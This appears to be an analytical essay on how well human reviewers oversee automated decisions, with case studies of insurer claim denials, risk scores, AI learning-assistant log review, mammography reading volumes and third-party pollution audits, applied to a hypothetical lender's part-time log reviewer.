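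That adds up to about 100 hours of work across all the doctors. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in January and February, which would have taken her about 40 hours at the average speed. If the doctors had spent 10 minutes on each of the 300,000 claims, as the lender's contractor does on each log, Cigna would have needed about 144 of them working full-time. Former Cigna doctors said they signed the denials in batches without opening a patient's file. "We literally click and submit," one said. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how quickly they had cleared these cases.

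Cigna replied that it used PxDx for only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that it automatically paid 94 per cent of the claims it checked this way, and that PxDx denials made up less than 1 per cent of all its claims. Patients had already received the treatment, and their doctors could resubmit a claim with a different diagnosis code. Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'* adds that the company sent a doctor no more than 50 claims at a time. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing that sets out both sides' positions, Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and said its doctors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim.

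The two accounts disagree about how carefully the doctors looked, but in both, the doctors did not routinely read the patient's medical records. The company also disputes its critics' description of PxDx as automated decision-making. Cigna (2023) said in a public statement that the software was neither artificial intelligence nor an algorithm, but Cigna (2025) admitted in its formal answer to a lawsuit that it used the process to determine whether certain services were medically necessary. What the software is called matters little here, because a doctor was endorsing a computer's result in either case.

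If the 1.2-second figure is right, nobody considered most of these claims individually. The denials could still have been correct. Software can compare two codes reliably, so any mistakes are more likely to be in the code a doctor's office entered or in Cigna's list of accepted diagnoses. A medical director who sees only the codes and the policy would struggle to find either kind of mistake, even with ten minutes per claim.

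Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed when Cigna refused to pay $350 for a vitamin D test that had confirmed he had a deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier documented deficiency. An outside doctor reversed the decision seven months after the test. The second doctor's letter referred to van Terheyden's records, so that doctor apparently did more than match codes, but still applied a standard that a patient could hardly meet before a first test.

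ProPublica also reported that an ordinary denial, in which a nurse and a doctor examined the claim, could cost a few hundred dollars, so it was often cheaper to pay for a low-cost test. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list. It expected to deny 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial, which is less than an ordinary review would have cost. The expense of real review had therefore protected patients with small claims, and batch signing removed that protection by making denials cheaper. This supports Green's argument that nominal human involvement can make a questionable automated process easier to adopt.

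Cigna expected its doctors to spend only slightly longer on decisions about more expensive care. Its internal dashboards in early 2022 listed four minutes for a prior authorization (approval that a patient needs before treatment) and four and a half for a hospital discharge decision, according to a later ProPublica article republished by PNHP, a physicians' group that campaigns for national health insurance. A former medical director recalled colleagues telling her they could not do the cases well in four minutes. The dashboards listed expected times, so they don't show how long the doctors spent.

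Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that a federal judge dismissed their claims for the unpaid benefits but let some plaintiffs continue to argue that Cigna breached its duties to members of its health plans and broke a California law requiring licensed physicians to decide medical necessity. According to the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages by August 2026, and the two sides proposed 29 October as the date for the plaintiffs to seek class-action status. The court had scheduled the trial for November 2027. The case is unlikely to resolve before then whether signing a batch of 50 denials counts as a physician's decision.

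### UnitedHealth's predictions of length of stay

In November 2023, patients and their families sued UnitedHealth, alleging that it used predictions from a tool called nH Predict in place of doctors to end patients' cover. The tool estimates how long older patients will need to stay in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. Its developer, naviHealth, became part of UnitedHealth in 2020. The patients are insured through Medicare Advantage, under which private companies provide the benefits of the government's Medicare programme.

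UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) gives the most recent detailed account of the reviewers. NaviHealth employs about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, who can approve coverage, but only its 122 medical directors can deny it. The medical directors are physicians who receive eight to twelve weeks of training for the role, and the company says they assess each patient's clinical information without relying on nH Predict.

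On paper, these doctors meet most of the requirements in the laws described earlier, since they have expertise, authority and access to clinical information. But the filing doesn't give the number of cases, so it's unclear how much time they have for each one. With about 16 coordinators for each medical director, a director working eight hours could spend half an hour on each case if every coordinator referred one a day, but only six minutes if every coordinator referred five.

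A prediction could also affect a patient's cover without the medical director seeing it. UnitedHealth says coordinators use nH Predict to help decide when to review whether a patient still qualifies, but that they set the schedule using their own clinical judgement. A patient whose first review is on day 15 can lose cover ten days sooner than one whose first review is on day 25, even if a doctor judges the medical evidence independently in each case.

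Reporters at STAT, a health news outlet, described much less freedom. According to the Online Journalism Awards' summary of their series, naviHealth set an overall target of keeping stays within 1 per cent of the days the algorithm projected, and staff who departed from its predictions risked being fired. For a predicted stay of 16.6 days, 1 per cent is about four hours. Because the target was overall, a coordinator could allow one patient extra days only if shorter stays elsewhere offset them. Under such a target, actual stays would closely match the predictions whether or not the predictions were accurate.

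Ross and Herman, who reported the series, obtained the records of a patient whose insurer had hired naviHealth. Two days before the denial, a medical director cited the algorithm's estimate of 16.6 days when asserting that she no longer met the criteria for coverage. Using the prediction as part of the argument for ending coverage is hard to reconcile with UnitedHealth's description of how medical directors work. However, the patient's insurer was not UnitedHealth, and the citation doesn't prove that the estimate decided the case.

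Denial rates are further evidence, but they are harder to interpret. Blumenthal (2025), the senior Democrat on a Senate investigations subcommittee, describes an inquiry that drew on more than 280,000 pages from the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers. It found that denials of admission to some facilities rose while the insurers were investing in predictive technology. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) wrote in a letter that insurers denied admission to nursing facilities, rehabilitation hospitals and long-term hospitals far more often than they denied other treatments. In its *Order*, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) cites the inquiry's finding that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019.

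Hiring naviHealth brought in new staff and procedures along with the tool, so we can't attribute the increase to the tool alone. UnitedHealth also says that naviHealth does not use nH Predict for rehabilitation or long-term hospitals, and that coordinators stopped using it for admissions in May 2023. The lawsuit mainly concerns decisions to end a patient's stay, and a rise in refused admissions is weak evidence about those, even if the same medical directors made both kinds of decision.

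The court ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents that could show far more about the quality of the review. They include the policies that applied before and after 2019, records of how the company evaluated and paid coordinators and medical directors, and documents on how the company's AI Review Board oversaw nH Predict. If medical directors received better evaluations for denying more cases, for example, their agreement with the tool would be weak evidence that it was right. UnitedHealth does not have to hand over the tool's source code or data.

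The magistrate judge's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to seek class-action status and sets a trial-ready date of about 6 December 2027. The remaining claims rest on UnitedHealth's written promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the plaintiffs argue that members overpaid for their plans because UnitedHealth did not keep this promise. A court could agree with them without deciding how many of the denials were medically wrong.

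### Spanish police and the VioGén score

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a man who has abused his partner will attack her again. An officer completes a questionnaire about the case, and the system assigns one of several risk levels, which helps determine how much protection the woman gets. Officers may raise the level but not lower it. The Spanish foundation Eticas reported in a 2022 external audit that officers kept the automatic result in 95 per cent of cases.

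Some of this agreement may be rubber-stamping, but the 95 per cent figure doesn't show how much. VioGén calculates the risk from the officer's own answers. An officer who believes a woman is in danger may record more warning signs in the questionnaire, and the system may then give a high level that needs no override. The 95 per cent also includes every case in which an officer thought the level was too high but had no power to reduce it. To measure how often officers really agreed, researchers would have to ask them for their own rating before showing them the system's.

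In 2024, The New York Times reported on a judicial review of 98 killings of women whom the police had assessed with VioGén, which had rated 55 of the victims at negligible or low risk. These deaths show that officers let stand some low scores for women who were later killed. They can't be used to calculate how often officers corrected scores that were too low, because a review of killings leaves out the women whom an officer protected by raising the score and the many women with low scores who came to no further harm.

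Later violence is also an awkward measure of the officers' judgement, because their decisions can prevent it. If an officer raises a woman's risk level and the extra protection works, the officer appears to have been too cautious. A fairer test would be for experienced assessors to do a blind second review of a random sample of case files.

### Allegheny County's accidental test

Call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did much better. They answer reports of suspected child abuse or neglect and decide whether the county should investigate. Since 2016, a tool has shown them a score from 1 to 20, calculated from county records, that estimates the child's risk of later being removed from home. For the highest scores, investigation was the default, and screeners needed a supervisor's approval to decline a case.

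For a time, a technical fault caused the tool to miscalculate some of its inputs, so screeners saw some scores that were too high or too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova compared the displayed scores with the correct ones in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). Screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

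The fault had the same effect as planting errors in the screeners' work, without making them suspect a test. Such errors help distinguish careful reviewers from idle ones, which an overall override rate cannot do. A reviewer who approves everything or overrides at random will follow right and wrong scores equally often. The screeners overrode the tool more often when it had made a mistake, so they must have been using some relevant information of their own.

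Most of that information probably came from the call, in which the caller described what had happened to the child. The tool did not take that description into account. The screener could also look up the family's history in the county's records. Screeners had the authority to make most decisions themselves, and many had presumably done the job before the tool existed, so they knew how to assess a call without a score. The lender's contractor has none of these advantages if she reads only the system's summary of an application after the refusal has gone out.

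The study is an imperfect measure of how well screeners catch errors. Screeners may have given more weight to a worrying call than to a low score without noticing that the score was wrong. The corrected score is also only an estimate of risk, so screeners who departed from the wrong score did not always make the right decision about the child. And setting aside a faulty score helped with that call but did not repair the fault, which kept affecting other calls until someone corrected the inputs.

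In a later study of four years of the screeners' decisions, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) found that following the tool alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the shares of Black and white children whose cases the county investigated. The screeners' actual decisions reduced the gap to 9 points. In interviews, the screeners said they looked at the family's whole situation and adjusted for things the tool could not take into account. This result is more encouraging than that of the European Commission's experiment, in which oversight by recruiters and bankers did not prevent discrimination. However, the smaller gap does not prove that the decisions were more accurate, because the two groups of children may have faced different risks.

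### What successful appeals leave out

Most deployers will never have a fault that reveals as much as Allegheny's did, so they often look for mistakes in appeals. In a follow-up article, ProPublica reported that members of Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans appealed about one in five denials of prior authorization, and that about 80 per cent of those appeals succeeded. The chair of a congressional committee suggested that, if the figures were similar for PxDx, patients were paying for care that their insurance should have covered.

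They may well differ. Prior authorization usually applies to expensive care that a patient is still waiting for, whereas PxDx applies to small bills for tests already done. Cigna estimated in an internal document that only 5 per cent of people would appeal a PxDx denial. Former employees told ProPublica that many patients would rather pay a bill of a few hundred dollars than go through an appeal.

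The complaint against UnitedHealth alleges that about 90 per cent of appealed denials are reversed and, according to The Hospitalist, that only 0.2 per cent of policyholders appeal. PBS reports that the same 0.2 per cent of the more than 49 million denials American insurers issued in 2021 were appealed, so the figure may not be specific to nH Predict. The table assumes that every appeal reached the right answer, and shows how little we can infer from such figures about all denials.

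| Out of 100,000 denials | Cigna's Medicare Advantage prior authorizations | UnitedHealth, as the complaint alleges |
|---|---|---|
| Appealed | 20,000 | 200 |
| Reversed on appeal | 16,000 | 180 |
| Upheld on appeal | 4,000 | 20 |
| Never appealed | 80,000 | 99,800 |
| Share of all denials that could be wrong | 16% to 96% | 0.18% to 99.98% |

The success rate among people who appeal an insurer's denial may not hold for people who don't. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, in which case the others would succeed less often if they appealed. But people who are very ill, or who don't understand the denial letter, may give up even when the insurer is plainly wrong, so an unchallenged denial isn't necessarily correct.

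An appeal can succeed even if the first reviewer made no mistake. The patient may have sent new medical records, or the doctor may have corrected a diagnosis code. Counting only formal appeals could also miss some of the denials that Cigna later reversed, because the company says it automatically pays a PxDx claim that a doctor resubmits with an accepted code. A useful record would give the reason for each reversal and show whether the necessary evidence was available to the first reviewer.

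Reversals can still help reveal a fault when a deployer sorts them by type. If patients won most appeals over vitamin D tests but few over other tests, Cigna would have good reason to examine its rule for vitamin D. The congressional committee asked Cigna how many PxDx denials each medical director had issued and how often patients appealed and won. Those figures would show which doctors signed the most denials and, if Cigna linked the two sets, whose denials were overturned most often on appeal. They would not show how many of the unchallenged denials were wrong.

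An insurer could estimate how many unappealed denials were wrong by having a doctor do a blind second review of a random sample, mixed with some approved claims, using full medical files. If ProPublica's figures are right, Cigna's medical directors spent about 100 hours signing 300,000 denials. In another 100 hours, a doctor who took half an hour per file could have re-examined 200 of those denials and estimated the share that were wrong to within about seven percentage points. A part-time reviewer could do that work in a few months, but it could not replace individual review where the law requires a doctor to consider every denial.

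## What field studies show about part-time reviewers

*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) reports on eight tutors who reviewed an AI system's logs for a whole lecture period. The tutors worked on a statistics course at a German university, where 159 students used an AI learning assistant to discuss weekly exercises. Besides teaching tutorials and marking, each tutor had to read at least five of the assistant's conversations a week, with the students' names removed, and write comments on how it should have behaved.

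Like the lender's contractor, the tutors were asynchronous reviewers, because the students already had the assistant's answers by the time a tutor read them. But the tutors had far less to read, as the students had only 2,493 interactions with the assistant in three months. If each interaction was a separate conversation, eight tutors each reading five a week for twelve weeks would have covered about 19 per cent of them, whereas the contractor reads 1 per cent of the lender's decisions.

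One researcher sat in on twelve weekly staff meetings without taking part. The tutors also completed four questionnaires and attended workshops after six and twelve weeks. After the first workshop, the researchers redesigned the review screen, and the tutors used the new version from week 9. None of the researchers helped run the course, which made it easier for the tutors to complain.

### What the tutors disliked

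The tutors called the work "boring", "tedious" and "like a chore". One said it was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons", because a tutor's job was to help students. But they generally found the amount manageable and were mostly content with how much freedom they had in doing it. They talked about the work less and less at the weekly meetings.

The tutors also didn't know exactly how the assistant was supposed to behave. A tutor who thinks students should struggle with a problem will object to a generous hint that another tutor would welcome. One tutor noticed that they had seen a problem in one conversation and the opposite problem in another. Faas and colleagues argue that no screen design can settle this, because somebody responsible for the assistant has to decide what it ought to do. Until that is decided, nobody can calculate a catch rate, because there is no agreed definition of an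 error.

The lender's contractor has a written lending policy, which makes her task clearer, but policies have gaps. If the policy doesn't mention overtime pay, she may count it as income one week and leave it out the next.

The tutors' most persistent complaint was that they couldn't see whether their comments had any effect. Seven of the eight raised this in the first workshop and all eight in the second. The lecturer had wanted to check the quality of the comments before letting them affect students, so the comments changed the assistant only once, in week 9, when the researchers turned the recurring ones into new instructions, mainly to keep explanations short and give away less in hints. The lecturer's caution was reasonable, given how inconsistent the comments were, but it left the tutors with little causal power, one of the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective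 oversight.

### Which changes helped

The change to the assistant was one of six that the researchers made in week 9.

| Change | What it did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation filter | Let tutors choose conversations by criteria such as length | One of the two most valued; made the work more varied |
| Peer sharing | Let tutors post a conversation for the others to discuss | The other most valued; created "a sense of community" |
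| Feedback inbox | Gave tutors comments on their reviews | Valued, but tutors wanted comments more often |
| Change to the assistant | Put recurring comments into practice | Valued, but happened only once |
| Save for later | Let tutors mark a conversation to return to | Mentioned little; one tutor used it to get advice from colleagues |
| Student messaging | Let tutors write to the student concerned | Mentioned little; allowed direct corrections, but students could not reply |

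Student messaging was the only one of the six that let a tutor correct a mistake for the student who had received it. The other five helped tutors choose, discuss or improve their reviews, or changed how the assistant treated students later.

After the changes, seven of the eight tutors gave higher ratings for mastery, and the eighth tutor's rating stayed the same. Mastery covered whether they had clear goals and knew how well they were doing. Before the changes, only one tutor's rating had risen between weeks 5 and 9, so practice alone had not raised most tutors' sense of mastery. But with eight people, six simultaneous changes and about three weeks of use, the study can't show which change raised the ratings. Some other ratings fell slightly, including how tolerable the work was, perhaps because the tutors were busier at the end of term.

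Faas and colleagues did not measure how many of the assistant's errors the tutors caught. They did not plant errors or have anyone else independently review the same conversations. The tutors may have caught most of the serious mistakes even when they were bored, and may have caught no more in the final weeks, when they were more satisfied. The study is therefore good evidence about how part-time log review feels to reviewers, but only indirect evidence about whether it works.

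Tutors liked the conversation filter because it let them pick the most stimulating conversations, but a dull conversation may contain a serious error. A deployer could let reviewers choose some of their logs, as long as it assigned the rest at random.

In earlier workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. They often tried to check everything and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to work out where the system was weak or to concentrate on borderline marks, an approach similar to risk-based sampling.

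### How much practice a reviewer needs

Breast screening provides better evidence on whether occasional reviewers are less accurate, because screening programmes record how many mammograms each person reads and which patients turn out to have cancer. eCFR's *Quality standards* requires American physicians who interpret mammograms to have read at least 960 in the previous 24 months. England's guidance, *Breast screening*, sets a minimum of 5,000 cases a year, about ten times the American rate. The Canadian Partnership Against Cancer's *Improving ACRs* reports that Canada's professional benchmark has risen from 480 a year to 1,000.

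England's figure began as expert opinion. *Optimum screening mammography reading volumes* (2021) later compared 759 English readers who examined 6.1 million women's mammograms over three years. Forty-two per cent read fewer than 5,000 a year. The estimated share of women recalled for further tests fell from 5.8 per cent for someone reading 2,000 a year to 3.8 per cent for someone reading 15,000. The number of cancers detected hardly changed with volume, so the busier readers mainly raised fewer false alarms.

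Practice may not be the cause, because programmes may encourage accurate readers to take on more work. The study also lacked data on how long people had been reading mammograms, and it did not count cancers that both of a woman's readers missed.

Other research is inconsistent. *A machine learning model based on readers' characteristics to predict their performances* cites eight studies that found no link between yearly volume and sensitivity (the share of cancers that a reader flags), five that found sensitivity rose with volume, and one that found a curved relationship. The results for false alarms are just as mixed. In Norway, radiologists did best when they read between 4,000 and 10,000 mammograms a year, according to RSNA's *Research Shows Connection Between Radiology Reading Volume and False-Positive Rates in Mammography*.

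One reason for the disagreement is that cancers are rare. Rosenberg and Seidenwurm (2019), in *Optimizing Breast Cancer Screening Programs*, put the rate at three to five per 1,000 screening mammograms, so someone reading 480 a year would see about two. They conclude that low-volume readers will never see enough cancers to be assessed properly. *Addressing the Challenge of Assessing Physician-Level Screening Performance* calculates that a physician must read about 2,770 screening mammograms a year for an assessor to be confident that the physician performs adequately.

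Researchers can avoid this problem by giving everyone the same test images, with many more cancers than usual. *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms* did this with 28 radiologists and 200 mammograms. The seven who did not routinely read mammograms found 84 per cent of the cancers, against 85 per cent for the others, but correctly cleared 56 per cent of the healthy women, against 66 per cent. Because about 15 per cent of the readings involved cancer, the test would not show whether occasional readers lose concentration when cancers are rare.

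Studies also differ in whether they measure experience over a whole career or a single year. *Cross-Atlantic differences in reading the same breast screening cases* found no significant difference between American radiologists who read more than 5,000 cases a year and those who read fewer. It attributes the low-volume readers' good results to the group's more than 15 years of experience. The study included only 16 American radiologists, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

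Differences between countries also complicate the comparisons. In Norway, two people read every mammogram and discuss their disagreements. Rosenberg and Seidenwurm report false-alarm or recall rates of about 4 per cent there, against 9 to 10 per cent in American and Canadian studies, and suggest that habits, training and the risk of lawsuits all contribute to the difference.

### How far this applies to log review

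The lender's contractor reads about 2,500 logs a year, well above the American minimum for mammograms and half the English one. Because a log takes her 10 minutes and a mammogram takes an experienced reader about half a minute, comparing how many errors each encounters is more useful than comparing volumes. At an error rate of 2 per cent, her logs contain about 50 errors a year, while an English radiologist reading 5,000 cases finds about 38 cancers. At 0.1 per cent, she would encounter only two or three errors a year, about as many as the cancers seen by someone who reads the American minimum.

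Radiologists also learn more from each case. Further tests usually show whether a woman they recalled had cancer, and in England they are expected to review cancers found between screenings. The contractor gets almost no such feedback. Cancers look much the same from year to year, while a new version of the lender's model may make new kinds of mistakes.

The lender therefore can't use the radiology rules to set a minimum number of logs for a reviewer to read. But the research gives it reason to expect more false alarms from an occasional reviewer than from a frequent one, even if she misses no more errors. If staff find that most of her disputes are unfounded, they may start to dismiss them all, including the correct ones.

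### Losing skill and losing touch

A reviewer who rarely does the underlying work may forget how to do it. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) reports a year-long study of a North American hospital system that had introduced AI to draft radiation treatment plans for cancer patients. Forty-two people took part, most of them doctors, physicists or dosimetrists (specialists who design the plans). Planning became 15 per cent faster, and early measures of quality improved slightly.

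The staff were less happy about the changes in their own abilities. "My intuition is rusting," one senior doctor said. A dosimetrist who used to draft three or four candidate plans by hand often stopped at one or two after seeing the AI's version. By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower and less proficient at planning by hand. The researchers asked two dosimetrists to make a plan without AI during a workshop, and both took longer than they used to.

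That exercise was informal, and most of the other evidence is self-reported. Ehsan and colleagues had no measurements of the same people's manual skill from before the system arrived. Being slower is also different from overlooking a bad plan. *Healthy skepticism in AI* (2026) provides some support from another field, citing a 2025 multi-hospital study by Budzyń and colleagues that documented a loss of skill among endoscopists after they had worked with AI.

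These clinicians used AI routinely, so their problem was different from that of a reviewer who reads logs once a week. A contractor who spends the rest of the week assessing loans by hand may keep her skills better than a full-time employee who only reviews AI decisions. But if she assesses loans with a similar AI system, she may lose those skills as the dosimetrists did.

*Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) models this process mathematically. In the model, workers less skilled than the AI system improve if they do more than a certain amount of the task themselves, and decline if they do less. Those furthest below the system's level learn fastest by doing the work and lose the most skill by leaving it to AI. One assumption is that people at or above the system's level keep their skill whatever they do, which is hard to reconcile with the senior clinicians' complaints that their skills had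 faded. The model supports scheduling regular practice, but doesn't show how many hours a loan reviewer would need.

Some of the hospital's staff had found ways to practise. One made at least one plan a week without AI. Another had colleagues guess the system's output before they ran it, with a free coffee for whoever came closest. A third person reviewed a case without AI after three quick approvals in a row. The lender could copy the first idea by giving its contractor a few complete applications each month without the system's decisions and asking her to decide them.

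A part-time reviewer can remain good at judging loans but lose familiarity with the system if it changes while she is away. None of these studies measured how much a reviewer forgets between weekly sessions. Under American mammography rules, physicians who fall below the minimum number of readings must read up to 240 mammograms under supervision before they work independently again, and they need eight hours of training before reading a new type of mammogram. A lender could similarly have someone check a contractor's first reviews after a three-month break, and brief her on each new model before she reads its decisions.

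### The case for part-time review

Part-time work does limit fatigue, because sessions are short. Norwegian radiologists who read more than 10,000 mammograms a year found fewer cancers, and *A survey by the European Society of Breast Imaging on radiologists' preferences* suggests that tiredness and time pressure could be the reason. The lender should still protect the contractor's sessions from other work, because *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance* cites research in which uninterrupted batch reading reduced recalls without affecting the number of cancers found.

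A second advantage is that a part-time reviewer can spend the rest of the week doing the same kind of work as the AI system. England's screening programme expects its mammogram readers to help assess the women who are recalled. The local director may exempt retired readers who recently spent at least five years in breast screening and had good results, but they must still attend team meetings and take part in audits. A retired underwriter could review a lender's logs on similar terms.

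The tutors had this advantage too, since they taught the subject themselves. One said that reviewing helped them reflect on how they supported students. However, some valued what they learned from the assistant's answers, and Faas and colleagues warn that this can make reviewers' judgement depend on the system they are supposed to assess. For example, an underwriter who learns what a good application looks like mainly from the lender's model may make the same mistakes as the model.

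Part-time reviewers can also give log review lower priority than their main job. The tutors thought of themselves as teachers, and at least one felt that overseeing AI wasn't a tutor's job. A busy underwriter might likewise leave her logs until the last hour of the week, even if the lender has officially given her enough time to read them.

### More hours or better conditions

The tutors' main complaints would have remained even if the university had doubled their hours. They would have read more conversations and still not known what counted as a mistake or whether their comments mattered. Their ratings for mastery rose in the final weeks, though the number of required reviews did not increase.

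Radiology offers a way to compare the effects of feedback and reading volume. *Effect of Radiologists' Diagnostic Work-up Volume on Interpretive Performance* (Buist, Anderson and Smith, 2014) examined how often 96 American radiologists read the follow-up images of women they had recalled themselves, which let them see whether their suspicions were right. Radiologists who did this more than 50 times a year flagged 87.0 per cent of cancers in the following year, compared with 81.1 per cent for those who did it 25 times or fewer. They also had a higher false-alarm rate, at 10.3 per cent compared with 6.7 per cent.

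Part of this difference may come from training, because the radiologists who did more follow-up were more likely to have specialised in breast imaging. They may also have become more willing to recall women, which would raise both rates. However, Buist and colleagues found that radiologists who did little follow-up of recalled patients, whether their own or others', flagged fewer cancers at every level of total reading volume.

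At the rates assumed earlier, the lender's contractor disputes about six logs a month, two of them correctly. If a member of staff took 15 minutes to explain the outcome of each dispute, feedback would take an hour and a half a month. These explanations would not cover the errors she had missed, so the lender should also show her the decisions that applicants had successfully appealed, along with the documents that proved the system wrong.

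Giving her power over the system is harder. If the lender changed its model after every comment, it would act on her false alarms as well as her correct findings. Instead, someone with authority over the model could review her findings each month, decide which ones need a repair, and tell her what changed and why her other findings led to no change. The tutors got one such change in three months.

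## What is known about contracted reviewers

Even if the lender explained the outcome of every dispute and repaired every fault its contractor found, she would still depend on the lender for her next contract, which may affect what she is willing to report. As an outsider, she may also know less about the system than the lender's staff, have less authority over it and see less of its data. Of these problems, researchers have studied incentives most rigorously, and their best evidence comes from pollution audits of Indian factories.

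### Who chooses and pays the reviewer

In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat introduced a yearly environmental audit for factories likely to pollute heavily. Each factory hired and paid an outside firm, whose staff visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the factory and the state regulator.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common type in the study. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements, and the regulator thought the reports too inaccurate to use for enforcement. This happened despite rules requiring audit teams to have technical qualifications and a new certificate every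 two years. A firm also could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify it for an inaccurate report.

With the regulator's help, the researchers ran a two-year experiment on 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. About half stayed under the old system. For the others, chosen at random, four things changed:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept that auditor.
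- A central pool, instead of the factory, paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to remeasure a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

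Late in the second year, the colleges also remeasured pollution at some factories under the old system. At these factories, 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed pollution within the legal limit. For airborne particles, auditors put 93 per cent of factories within the limit, but 59 per cent of the colleges' readings were above it. Of the auditors' particle readings, 73 per cent were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the colleges' readings, so auditors seem to have picked figures that would not attract attention.

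Under the new system, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report a false pass. Some false reporting continued, since 39 per cent of their particle readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent of the colleges'. Nine firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both systems at once, and they reported significantly more pollution at the factories that were not paying them, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

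About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower among factories under the new system than among the others. The worst polluters accounted for the reduction, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This fits how the regulator punished factories. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 per cent of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

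Because the four changes were introduced together, the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Auditors could take a higher fee without doing better work if nobody rechecked it, and rechecks would achieve less if lenient auditors could still expect factories to rehire them. The pollution auditors reported jumped when accuracy pay began, which is some weaker evidence that this pay had an effect of its own.

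Gujarat reformed its audits in 2015. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, software now assigns auditors at random, so that neither auditors nor officials can influence who audits whom. The University of Chicago's EPIC India reports that the new guidelines also require someone to double-check the auditors' work.

### What carries over to log review

The lender's contractor is in much the same position as an auditor under Gujarat's old system if the manager responsible for the AI system hires her, reads her reports and decides whether to renew her contract. A single lender has no central pool to pay into, but its board's audit committee could choose the reviewer, pay her from a separate budget and receive her findings. A financial regulator could go further and assign reviewers to lenders at random from an approved list.

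Reading 208 logs properly takes about 35 hours. If a firm offers to do it for the price of ten hours' work, the lender should ask which parts of the review it plans to skip.

Random rechecks would work less well for the lender. More than 40 per cent of the colleges' readings at factories under the old system exceeded the limit, so a surprise visit had a good chance of exposing a false report. Only 2 per cent of the lender's decisions are wrong. Someone who rechecked a random 20 per cent of the contractor's logs would read about 42 a month and find fewer than one error on average, including any the contractor had already caught, so seeded errors would be a better basis for accuracy pay. The colleges also took new samples at the factory instead of rereading the auditor's report. The equivalent for a loan would be checking the applicant's payslips.

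The analogy has two larger limits. First, Gujarat's auditors knew how to measure pollution and often chose not to, which better incentives can fix, but a bonus will not help a contractor notice a misread income if the log contains no sign of it. Second, the auditors reported to a regulator that could close a factory, while the contractor reports to the lender, which can ignore her. If the factories cleaned up because they feared penalties, as Duflo and colleagues think, honest log review may change very little at a lender where nobody has to act on it.

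### Working to a target

Content moderation is the largest outsourced review of machine-flagged decisions. Software or users flag posts that may break a platform's rules, and moderators, many of them employed by outside firms, decide what happens to each post. Software settles the easier cases, and HIIG's *Inside content moderation* (2025) notes that the cases left for people are often the most complex and distressing. Moderators have more power than reviewers who only read logs, because moderators' decisions take effect, but their working conditions show what can happen when a company outsources human judgement on a large scale.

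Most of the figures come from moderators' own accounts. *To let content be or not be* (Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas, 2025) draws on interviews with 16 moderators in India. The University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025) gives the workloads from that study, and NRI Affairs' *Hard labour conditions of online moderators* adds the accuracy target. The other rows in the table come from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Behind TikTok's boom* (2022), Zeale's *Reports detail conditions for Kenyan workers training AI and moderating content* and a Gizmodo article about former YouTube moderators, some of whom had sued the company.

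| Moderators | Items per day | Time per item | Accuracy target |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, 2025 | About 1,500 | 15–20 seconds | 95% |
| TikTok, Colombia, 2022 (one moderator) | 900 | About 15 seconds | Yes, level not stated |
| Meta, Kenya | Not stated | Up to 50 seconds | Not stated |
| YouTube | 100–300 | Not stated | 95–98% |

Chatterjee used screen-sharing to watch moderators work. They dealt first with the items they could assess quickly and left the complex ones. On some platforms it took two steps to remove a post but four to make it less visible, so moderators were more likely to remove it. One moderator said they would never recommend the slower option "as it would take time".

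Pressing "agree" is usually the quickest action in log review. Suppose the lender paid its contractor a fixed sum per log. If she took ten minutes to read a log and an hour to write up a dispute, she would lose the pay for six logs each time she disputed a decision.

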